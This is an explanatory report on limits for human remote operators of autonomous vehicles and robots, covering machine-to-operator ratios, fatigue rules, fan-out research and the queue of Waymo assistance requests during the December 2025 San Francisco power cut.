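# Limits on Remote Operators of Autonomous Machines: Machines per Operator, Session Length and Fatigue Rules

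## What remote operators do and what the rules limit

Remote operators watch, advise or drive autonomous machines from a distance. Driverless taxis, shuttles, trucks, drones and delivery robots depend on them because the software still can't handle every situation alone. Much of the commercial appeal is that one operator can often serve several machines, while a safety driver on board serves only one. Because a person can attend to only so much at once, and for only so long, rules limit the number of machines per operator and the hours at the screen, and require rest between shifts.

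Few such rules are binding so far. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an investigation of seven American self-driving companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found no federal standards for their remote assistance. In Australia, the National Transport Commission's consultation paper *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024) lists operator fatigue among the risks to manage, but it is a proposal, not a binding rule.

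### Watching, advising and driving

Remote monitoring means watching machines continuously to notice when one needs help. For example, one person in a control room might watch camera feeds from a dozen automated shuttles, looking for a shuttle that has stood still too long or a passenger who has fallen. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) calls this person a fleet manager and reserves "remote operator" for the colleague to whom the fleet manager passes any vehicle in difficulty. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021), a study for the British government by the transport consultancy TRL, uses the term for both jobs, applying it to anyone who supervises an automated vehicle from a remote location.

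Remote assistance means answering a machine's request with information or advice while the machine keeps driving itself. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a robotaxi that reaches roadworks where the cones are arranged unusually and sends a human agent a question about which lane they close. The agent looks at live camera feeds and a 3D model of the scene, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. The car's software evaluates the answer and remains in control.

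Remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating a machine from a distance. For example, an employee in a car-sharing company's control room might drive an empty car to the next customer. *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), from Germany's federal road research institute (BASt), lists this use and freight runs between depots.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) classifies remote work by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software. The work is assistance if the input feeds perception or planning, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or to the brakes and steering. Having a steering wheel at the desk therefore doesn't make the work driving. An operator could turn the wheel only to show that a dark patch ahead is a shadow the car can roll over, which would still be assistance.

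Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as part of whichever task it serves, because they think nobody can monitor effectively without knowing what to look for. This is a reasonable way to describe vehicle control, but it works less well for limits on working time, because someone who watches screens for three hours and steps in once has spent nearly all of that time monitoring. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues expected monitoring to take up a large part of an operator's day.

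The three kinds of work place different demands on the operator. Sustained monitoring requires steady attention over long stretches in which almost nothing happens, and the operator cannot control when the one important event will come. *Attune* (2026), which covers the remote monitoring of robots such as sidewalk delivery machines, distinguishes this kind of monitoring from brief checks after an alert. An operator who only responds to alerts has a job closer to assistance.

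Operators who provide remote assistance work in short bursts. Each request presents an unfamiliar scene, and the operator has to work out what surrounds the vehicle before deciding anything. Decisions such as which lane to take or whether a gap is wide enough take seconds, according to the industry definitions reprinted in the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024). Remote driving mainly involves steering and emergency braking, which happen over milliseconds.

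Researchers disagree about how much can go wrong during brief remote assistance. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues wrote that assistance should not be time-critical or safety-critical. Koopman objects in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that operators decide whether an object is a person and when a car may break a traffic rule. He considers these driving decisions, whatever the company calls them. His main example is from January 2024, when a Waymo robotaxi went through a red light on an operator's mistaken command and a moped rider in the cross traffic fell, without reported injury. This case shows that bad advice can create a hazard, so a rule that exempts assistance because the software steers would leave out operators whose alertness affects road safety.

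Some requests also occupy the operator for longer than it takes to answer them. If the operator tells a vehicle to proceed past an object its software flagged, the vehicle may leave the conditions it was designed for, and its collision avoidance may no longer be reliable. Shi and colleagues say the operator must then keep watching that vehicle.

Remote driving requires the operator to watch and control one vehicle continuously. A cap on machines per operator therefore adds little during a drive, but the length of the drive matters a great deal. BASt accordingly distinguishes continuous remote driving, where a person drives the whole trip, from event-based remote driving, where a person takes over for a difficult stretch and then hands the vehicle back.

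One person may do more than one of these jobs in an hour. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its remote assistants can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Wolf and colleagues cite an argument that nobody can support one vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time, because understanding that vehicle's situation takes too much attention. If that is right, the rest of the fleet goes unwatched whenever the only person monitoring it accepts a request, and a limit based on job titles would not account for this.

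### The four quantities

One of the four quantities a rule can limit is the number of machines per operator, which regulators and companies write as a ratio, 1:N. A "minimum of 1:3" means at most three machines per operator. According to *GURU* (2026), American law prohibits one person from flying more than one small civil drone at a time without a waiver.

The other quantities are lengths of time. A session is time at the workstation without a break long enough to count under the rule. The duty period is the whole shift, including breaks. Rest is the time between shifts.

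Suppose an operator logs in at 06:00, takes a ten-minute coffee break at 07:50 and a half-hour meal break at 09:00, finishes at 14:00 and logs in again at 22:00. If only breaks of thirty minutes or more count, the coffee break does not end the first session, which lasts three hours. The second lasts four and a half. The duty period is eight hours, which looks ordinary. The rest period is also eight hours, which is short for someone who has to travel home, eat and sleep. This schedule would satisfy a nine-hour cap on the duty period but break a two-hour cap on sessions twice and an eleven-hour minimum for rest once. It does not show how many vehicles the operator had on the screen.

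### What 1:20 can mean

Hours are fairly easy to define, but the ratio of machines to operators is harder because each side can be counted in several ways. The machines may be all those the company owns, those on the road, or those that need help at a given moment. The operators may be everyone on the payroll, everyone on shift, or only the people at a desk.

A hypothetical company has 400 robotaxis. On a Friday evening, 240 of them are on the road, and 24 need help at the busiest moment. Of the company's 80 operators, 16 are on shift, with 12 at their desks and four on a break.

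| Machines counted | Operators counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 400 owned | 80 employed | 1:5 |
| 240 on the road | 12 at the desk | 1:20 |
| 24 needing help now | 12 at the desk | 1:2 |

All three ratios are accurate for the same evening. The 1:2 ratio describes the worst moment, even though it sounds the safest, because an operator who can assist only one car at a time leaves another waiting. The 1:5 ratio is almost useless as a measure of workload, since most of those 80 people are at home. The 1:20 ratio holds only while breaks stay staggered. If four more operators leave their desks at once, eight remain and the ratio becomes 1:30 with no more cars on the road. Break rules and ratio rules therefore need to be written together, or a company can comply with the break rule by breaching the ratio rule.

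Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent per 43 vehicles. This ratio counts the whole fleet, including any cars parked or charging. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described the agents as "overseeing" the robotaxis, but Waymo states that they only answer requests and do not continuously monitor vehicles. The ratio therefore does not show how many cars an agent watches at once. The number of cars needing help at the same time would be more useful, but outsiders cannot work it out because all seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their operators step in.

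Average workload alone does not settle how many machines one operator should handle. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages put no upper limit on simultaneous alerts. Research on fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, starts from similar timings. Anyone drafting a legal limit has to choose what to count on each side of the machine-to-operator ratio and whether to count it over a whole shift or at the busiest minute.

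### Fatigue, vigilance, overload and underload

An operator's performance can fall for several reasons, including the tiredness that advocates of limits often mention, and each reason calls for a different limit.

*Cabin Crew Fatigue Management*, from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, ICAO, defines fatigue as a reduced capacity to work and attributes it to lost sleep, long hours awake, the body clock and workload. An operator who slept badly can be fatigued before the first session starts, and shorter sessions will not prevent that. Limits on the duty period, minimum rest and care with night shifts address it more directly.

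The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or the rise in reaction time, as a watching task goes on. It can affect a well-rested person at ten in the morning, and the usual remedy is a shorter session or a change of task. (How quickly it sets in is a question for experiments.)

Overload occurs when more demands arrive at once than the operator can handle. When a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a "concentrated spike" of requests to remote staff, according to a company blog post quoted by The Spokesman-Review. Supervising many machines can also cause overload. *GURU* cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots and the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. The useful limits here are fewer machines per operator and enough spare staff for peak demand, because even a well-rested operator can be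 overloaded.

Underload means having too little to do. The industry specialists whom Kalaiyarasan and colleagues interviewed expected it to lead to distraction, and some recommended a method used in aviation and rail, which is to show false events on the screen and check that the operator notices them. Koopman worries that remote safety drivers may react slowly to a vehicle's error after a long quiet spell. Underload is difficult for regulators because the obvious safety measure, fewer machines per operator, can make it worse. Rotating operators between monitoring and answering requests probably helps more than further reducing the number of machines each one oversees.

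Workload and fatigue also interact. ICAO's *FM Approaches* notes that low workload can unmask existing sleepiness, while high workload can exceed what a fatigued person can handle. So a 1:20 ratio that suits a rested operator at noon may be too demanding at four in the morning, and the same operator may fall asleep on a quiet night with three vehicles.

### Fixed limits and fatigue risk management

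Aviation regulators control fatigue in two ways, and rules for remote operation are likely to draw on both. One is the prescriptive limit, a fixed number that the state sets and the employer must stay within, such as a maximum duty period of ten hours. ICAO acknowledges that science does not determine the right number, and it calls these limits "informed boundaries", which a state draws after assessing the risk.

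The alternative is a fatigue risk management system (FRMS), in which the employer measures fatigue in its own operation and manages the risk, with the state's approval. A robotaxi company with such a system might collect fatigue reports from its operators, compare response times hour by hour, find that night staff slow down after eighty minutes, and shorten the night sessions. Under a fixed two-hour limit, the company would have no duty to check for such a slowdown. An employer with an FRMS still needs maximum duty times and minimum rest periods, but it proposes them itself. They may be looser than the standard limits if the employer can show the regulator that the risk stays acceptable.

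Critics say fixed limits treat all operations alike. IATA's *Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)* (2025) argues that complying with the limits does not in itself make an operation safe, and that some rosters outside them would be safe enough. IATA represents airlines, which gain from flexible rosters, but the Dutch aerospace centre NLR makes much the same criticism. It describes fixed limits as a single line of defence, whereas an FRMS has several.

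Fixed limits are easier to check, however, because an inspector only has to measure time. To judge an FRMS, the inspector must understand the employer's data and methods, and ICAO warns that an FRMS may reduce safety instead of improving it where a state lacks the resources for that oversight. It advises states to have sound fixed limits in place before they allow an FRMS, because inspectors assess an FRMS against those limits. A country that has never set hours for remote operators therefore has no baseline for that assessment.

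## How many robots one person can handle: the fan-out experiments

A regulator who wants to cap the number of machines per operator also has little to start from. The closest thing to a baseline is more than twenty years of research on fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle at once. Researchers estimate fan-out from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with one robot before turning to the next.

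Most of the experiments used simulated search robots or drones, and many of the participants were students, so nobody should copy the numbers into a rule for robotaxis. The experiments are more useful for showing how the numbers changed when the task, the screen or the robots changed.

### The basic formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up. Each robot goes through a repeating cycle. The operator deals with it for the interaction time (IT), and then it works alone for the neglect time (NT). It therefore occupies the operator for this share of the cycle:

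share of attention = IT / (IT + NT)

If all the robots are alike, fan-out (FO) is the number of such shares that fit into the operator's whole time:

FO = 1 / share = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a delivery robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. It takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so one operator can handle ten such robots, a fan-out of ten. The operator helps each robot in turn and finishes with the tenth just as the first needs help again. No robot waits, but the operator has no spare time. If the operator pauses for a sip of water, or one request takes ninety seconds, the robots next in line have to wait.

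A remotely steered car is at the other extreme. Its neglect time is close to zero, so it takes nearly all of the operator's attention and the fan-out is one.

Neglect time depends on the machine and on a threshold that somebody has to set. Olsen and Goodrich describe how a robot's effectiveness falls as time passes since the operator last attended to it. Neglect time ends when effectiveness drops below the threshold. A robotaxi company could set the threshold at the moment a car stops, or when it starts to behave hesitantly. The second choice gives a shorter neglect time and fewer cars per operator. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, even if it then gets less done.

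### Adding the time robots spend waiting

The basic formula holds only if robots need help in turn and the operator responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time robots spend waiting. A robot may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Waiting time (WT) is the sum of the two:

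FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the example, suppose each robot waits half a minute in a queue and another minute and a half before the operator notices it. WT is then two minutes, and the estimated fan-out falls from ten robots to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1, or four.

This version is more cautious than a simple time budget. With four robots on a twelve-minute cycle, the operator handles robots for only four minutes in every twelve. But the formula counts a minute a robot spends waiting for the operator the same as a minute of work, because the robot needed the operator during both.

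To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them with piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. The researchers also varied the software. The simplest version was a table of text, and the most automated armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

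Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% even for the most automated version of the software, and by as much as 67% for the others. Most of the waiting happened because operators had not noticed a problem. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues, and made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

One version of the software, which highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, backfired because operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones needing attention. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. Even so, a large share of the waiting occurred because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed help, and answering requests faster doesn't shorten that wait. For remote operation, clear alerts may therefore raise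 an operator's capacity more than faster tools for answering requests.

### Why harder tasks mean fewer robots

Before their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell found simulations in which one person controlled one to 12 drones, or one to eight ground vehicles. Much of that range comes from differences in the task and in how much the machines can do alone.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), varied both. They ran races in which groups of eight people searched simulated mazes for ten targets. They offered prizes because some earlier volunteers, who were paid for their time, had made little effort. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number of active robots. All the robots had the same controls, but they differed in how they dealt with obstacles.

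| Type of robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and tries to continue | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a way around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Having fewer obstacles raised fan-out by almost 80% for the planning robots but only about 25% for the simplest ones. If capable road vehicles behave the same way, a company that measures its operators' capacity on easy streets will get a high figure that drops sharply once the cars move to harder streets.

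Fan-out also depended on display size and robot speed. When Olsen and Wood reduced the display from 1600 × 1200 pixels to 800 × 600, so that people had to scroll around the maze, the fan-out of the planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97. In another test, making the bouncing robots five times as fast cut their fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62, because a faster robot reaches its next problem sooner. These results probably overstate somewhat how many robots a person can handle. The simulated robots never crashed, so people could trust them more than real ones, and a robot counted as active whenever it was moving.

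Difficulty also lengthens the interaction itself. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking the robots and choosing one, recalling that robot's goals and problems, working out what it should do, and giving the command. Only the last two matter much when a person operates a single machine. The second is the time spent switching, which recurs whenever the operator turns from one robot to another.

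A remote operator of road vehicles might switch from a car stuck behind a delivery van to one at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic. The operator then has to find out where the second car is, what it was about to do and what the officer wants, and nothing learned from the van helps. Suppose rebuilding this awareness takes half a minute and the decision takes another two minutes, while harder streets shorten the neglect time from nine minutes to five. The basic fan-out is then 5 / 2.5 + 1, or three robots instead of ten, before counting any waits.

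The time an operator needs to reorient after switching machines is difficult to measure. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from cursor movements when a person had selected a drone, but not when that person had understood its situation. A company that records only how long its operators take to answer requests would have the same problem.

### The best team size in practice

In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested whether the formulas could predict the best number of robots. Twelve people controlled teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to bring objects out of a maze. Each time a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in camera footage. Operators scored a point for each object they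 got out and lost one for each robot still in the maze when time ran out.

Scores were highest with four to six robots. The last two columns of the table show the formulas' results using the timings, in seconds, from each team size.

| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Waiting time | Basic fan-out | Fan-out with waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
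| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Neither formula estimated fan-out well. The basic estimate nearly doubled as people received more robots, even though the robots were the same. The version that included wait times was steadier, but its estimate was fewer than two robots, while people did best with four to six.

The neglect times explain part of the problem. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, a later paper by Crandall and Cummings on the same experiment, reports that people with only two robots tended to micromanage them and changed the robots' routes whenever they seemed to behave oddly, which shortened the neglect times. With more robots, neglect times were longer because people let each robot run until it reached its goal, and the goals lay deeper in the maze. So a company can't calculate how its operators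 would manage eight vehicles each by timing them with two. It has to observe them with close to the intended number.

Teams of six and eight robots collected around three more objects than teams of two, though many of those objects were harder to reach. But the larger teams also lost more robots than the smaller teams, and operators became worse at choosing which robot to help next. With eight robots, each robot spent about half its time waiting, so only about four were moving or getting help at any moment.

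A person with eight robots could have left two outside. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, checked whether people did this in a similar study of 16 people, where four to six robots again gave the best scores. Only three people held robots back. On average, people with eight robots sent more than six into the building in the first minute, then had to hurry robots out carrying nothing in the last minute. This is fairly good evidence for having someone other than the operator set a cap, since most people did not recognise their own limit even when using fewer robots would have raised their score.

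### What the operator believes about the robot

More recent work addresses an ambiguity in neglect time. A robot may be able to work alone for nine minutes, but the operator decides when to return to it, based on what they think it can do. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into the robot's ability and the operator's estimate of that ability. In its model, the robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the gap between ability and estimate grows. In a study, the model predicted fan-out better than the two most common older models, both of which overestimated it.

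Operators can underestimate or overestimate how long a robot can be left alone. The robot in the earlier example works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. An operator who trusts it for only four minutes will return every five, which leaves time for five robots instead of ten. If the operator trusts it for fifteen minutes, it will stop after nine and wait six for help. With ten such robots, only about six will be moving or getting help at any moment.

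*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulation that can measure these beliefs directly. The player sends robots around a map to fetch keys and open locks, and estimates how long each robot will work by itself. In the first version of the game, the player cannot track the robots continuously after that, and sees only projected paths and countdown timers based on those estimates. The software counts the active robots every second.

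A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), added uncertainty from the surroundings, the robots' behaviour and the interactions, and again found the new model more accurate than the older ones. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, extended the model to operators who command robots in groups. Group commands let one person run a larger team, but they reduce that person's ability to observe and direct each robot.

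The older models give too high a number in these studies and too low a number in the maze experiment, and much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. Crandall and Cummings looked for the team size with the best score, which was four to six. The escape-room software counts active robots. By that measure, the eight-robot teams in the maze had a fan-out of about four, slightly below the 4.3 that the basic formula gives for them. A rule that cites a fan-out figure should therefore state whether it means machines assigned to an operator or machines actually working.

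The research on belief also matters for companies that often update their driving software. If an update lets a car handle roadworks alone, operators who remember the old version will probably keep checking on it for a while. An update that makes the car worse at something is more dangerous, because operators will leave it alone for too long.

### Working below full capacity

Fan-out research began as a search for the largest number of robots one person could run. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo asked whether people should work at that maximum. They had 48 people search simulated buildings for bombs, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had six robots. The others had those six plus eight more that swept the ground outside for mines.

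In the version with six robots, people working alone kept an average of 3.47 robots busy, while people in pairs kept 2.19 busy each. In the version with mines, people in pairs reported less mental effort and time pressure, and they answered 42% more of a simulated commander's questions during the task. This spare attention seems valuable for remote operation because operators also have to notice things that nobody has pointed out to them.

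The lighter load did not clearly improve the search itself. A pair found about 30 mines, compared with 28 for one person. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small difference to the task, because most of the mines lay near the entrances to the buildings and the rest were increasingly hard to find. A second operator might help more on a task where targets don't become so hard to find, but this experiment can't show that.

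Whetten and colleagues then ran a computer simulation in which an operator with free time could return to a robot before its performance had dropped to the minimum. The team did best when the operator had about 50% spare capacity. Two operators who ran five robots each, although each could have handled eight, outperformed one operator who ran ten, even after a 20% deduction for the effort of communicating. The 50% figure comes entirely from the model, which assumes that a robot's performance rises steadily for as long as the operator helps it. Whetten and colleagues warn that the best amount of spare capacity depends on such assumptions. The result is a reason to test lighter loads with real operators, but a regulator couldn't use it to justify a legal limit.

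### When a team can be larger than the estimate

Scheduling research, by contrast, suggests that the fan-out formula can underestimate how many robots one person can handle. Mau and Dolan (2006), in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, designed a method for choosing which robot the operator should help next to minimize the robots' lost time. In simulations, it allowed one person to supervise more robots than an existing method had predicted, especially when some tasks took much longer than others. Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, used mathematics and simulation to reach a more general conclusion that the fan-out estimate is a lower bound on the maximum team size when task lengths vary or the robots differ. Others had presented it as an upper bound.

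A variant of the ten-robot example shows how this can happen. Suppose the robots still average nine minutes of working alone and one minute of help, but the actual times vary at random. Sometimes three robots need help at once, and sometimes none does. A standard queueing calculation, assuming exponentially distributed times, shows that the operator is busy about 83% of the time and each robot waits an average of two minutes for help. With 14 robots, the operator is busy 97% of the time and the team gets slightly more than one extra robot's worth of work done, but the average wait grows to four and a half minutes.

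Whether the larger team is better depends on how much harm a wait does. If the robots are surveying an empty field, a robot that stands still for four minutes loses only four minutes of surveying, so the operator may as well have 14. The maze experiment was similar for most of its eight minutes, because an idle robot didn't hurt the result until the end. This may be why people did best with more robots than their timings suggested. But a stopped robotaxi can block a tram line or a fire engine, and extra output from a larger team can't make up for the longer wait. For such machines, it makes more sense to treat the fan-out estimate as an upper limit.

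### Why fan-out is not a staffing level

The estimate is too high for planning shifts, even as an upper limit. Cummings and Mitchell state that their formula, which includes waiting times, gives only an upper limit on how many vehicles one person can control, not a prediction. The formula is based on identical vehicles that operate independently, but a burst water main can stop several cars on the same street. It also uses averages, so it does not account for the queues that form when many vehicles need help at the same time.

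The experiments were also short. People worked for eight minutes at a time in the maze study and for half an hour with the drones, so fatigue had almost no effect on the results.

A common way to leave a margin is to limit utilisation, the share of an operator's available time spent handling machines. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the original example, where each robot takes up a tenth of the operator's time, a 70% limit would allow seven robots instead of ten. Keeping 50% of the operator's time spare, as in the simulation by Whetten and colleagues, would allow five, and the formula with two minutes of waiting gave four. None of these is the correct number for real vehicles, but all three are well below the theoretical maximum.

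A margin on utilisation is not enough when machines rarely need help. Directly scaling up the averages for the laboratory robots in *Reverse to Advance* would allow 32 to 117 robots per operator, or 22 to 82 with the 70% limit, and nobody could keep track of 82 robots.

The same arithmetic gives a rough test for companies that publish only a ratio of vehicles to agents. Waymo's figures come to about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty. If every vehicle were on the road and needed one minute of help every 43 minutes, the agents would be busy all the time. For agents to be busy less than 70% of the time, each vehicle could need a minute of help only about once an hour. Waymo has not disclosed how often its vehicles need help.

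## When many vehicles ask for help at once: the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

How often a fleet needs help can change within an hour. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut left traffic lights dark across nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis sent remote operators more requests than they could answer promptly. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply. The event is unusually well documented because the state regulator and the city both pressed Waymo for figures.

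### From the first dark signals to the suspension

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote operator to confirm that it may go, and it stays put until someone replies. Waymo explained in its first account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that it introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

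Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm the company began calling cars back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out. Waymo does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. Nightfall and a growing number of junctions without working signals are plausible reasons.

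Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says this count includes stops in ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to fetch the car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this must be a count of stops, since a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the zone.

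*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, cites 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a stopped Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a stopped Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars themselves, while the city's records show at least four.

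Waymo's phone line for emergency services also backed up. City dispatchers trying to get cars moved called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had delayed answers on this line too.

A queue of requests probably doesn't explain every blocked street. Well before the surge, firefighters who reached the burning electricity substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which could have interrupted contact with operators. But Waymo attributes the slow replies to the number of requests, and this fits the timing of most of the trouble. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software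 did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". According to Waymo, the cars waited for an operator, as their designers intended.

### What Waymo changed and what regulators asked for

By the end of January, Waymo had added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead signals rise suddenly, so that staff can react sooner. Waymo could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. In March it told the supervisors that it had increased training for staff on the emergency line and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

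The CPUC asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, why and for how long, how the stops had affected emergency services, and what it had done to prevent a repeat. Waymo's representative conceded at a conference on 9 January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company at first treated the number of stops as confidential. It disclosed the number three weeks later but did not say how long the stops lasted.

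The CPUC's questions about the outage did not cover the number of remote operators on duty. City supervisors asked for the ratio of operators to vehicles at a hearing on 2 March, but Waymo declined to give it. Waymo's disclosed figure of roughly 70 agents on duty is worldwide and dates from February 2026, so nobody outside the company can calculate the ratio for the night of the power cut.

San Francisco's agencies asked the CPUC to work with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles on a rule requiring each company to have an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies on the plan, test it in exercises and update it as the fleet grows. Waymo opposed industry-wide requirements, arguing in a reply that each company should write its own plan and decide for itself whether to reduce its fleet in an emergency. SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026),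 part of the union's case against Waymo, reproduces the reply.

In May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for its procedures in major disruptions before deciding whether to let the company serve more of California. They approved the expansion in August. Their decision, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), accepts Waymo's description of its incident teams and other measures. It sets no minimum number of remote operators and no maximum wait for a car that requests help. San Diego's transit operator had objected that Waymo cars might block its buses and trolleys, as in San Francisco. The staff ruled this outside their review because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for safety on the road.

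### A queue with invented numbers

Waymo has not published enough data to reconstruct its queue, so the figures in this example are invented. A company has 800 cars on the road. Each requests help at random times, once an hour on average, and a request takes an operator 30 seconds on average. About 13.3 requests arrive each minute, which keeps an average of 6.7 operators busy.

Seven operators might therefore seem enough. But requests arrive unevenly, and an operator who is idle during a quiet minute can't save that time for a busy one. The Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a request has to wait. For N operators and a load of *a* (6.7 here, and always less than N):

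P(wait) = X / (X + S), where X = (aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − a), and S is the sum of aᵏ / k! for k from 0 to N − 1

mean wait = P(wait) × average handling time / (N − a)

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, and that any free operator can take the next request.

| Operators | Cars per operator | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Mean wait over all requests |
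|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 67% | 17% | 1.6 seconds |
| 9 | 89 | 74% | 31% | 4 seconds |
| 8 | 100 | 83% | 53% | 12 seconds |
| 7 | 114 | 95% | 86% | 78 seconds |

The wait grows so steeply because the second formula divides by the spare capacity, N − a. That capacity is equivalent to 3.3 operators when there are ten in total, but only a third of an operator when there are seven.

If a power cut made every car request help ten times as often, about 133 requests would arrive each minute. Ten operators can answer 20 a minute, so under the formula's assumptions the queue would grow by about 113 requests a minute for as long as the surge lasted.

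In a real fleet the queue has a limit, because a waiting car doesn't send another request. Even so, nearly half of the 800 cars are standing still within five minutes. If the surge continues, the queue levels off at about 670 cars, and each waits more than half an hour for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give. If requests return to normal after five minutes, the ten operators still need about 40 minutes to clear the backlog. A similar lag may partly explain why most of San Francisco's reports came between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

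### What the queue means for a ratio rule

A small increase in the number of vehicles per operator can greatly lengthen the wait. When one of eight operators goes on a break, the ratio moves from 1:100 to 1:114 and the mean wait rises from 12 seconds to 78. A company whose operators are almost always busy therefore can't give one a break without a replacement.

The same ratio can also produce very different waits, so a rule that sets only a ratio does not limit how long cars wait. In the example, ten operators share 800 cars, and any of them can answer any car. If each operator instead had a fixed group of 80 cars, the ratio would still be 1:80 and the utilisation 67%, but the mean wait would be one minute, because a car would have to wait for its own operator even when the other nine were free.

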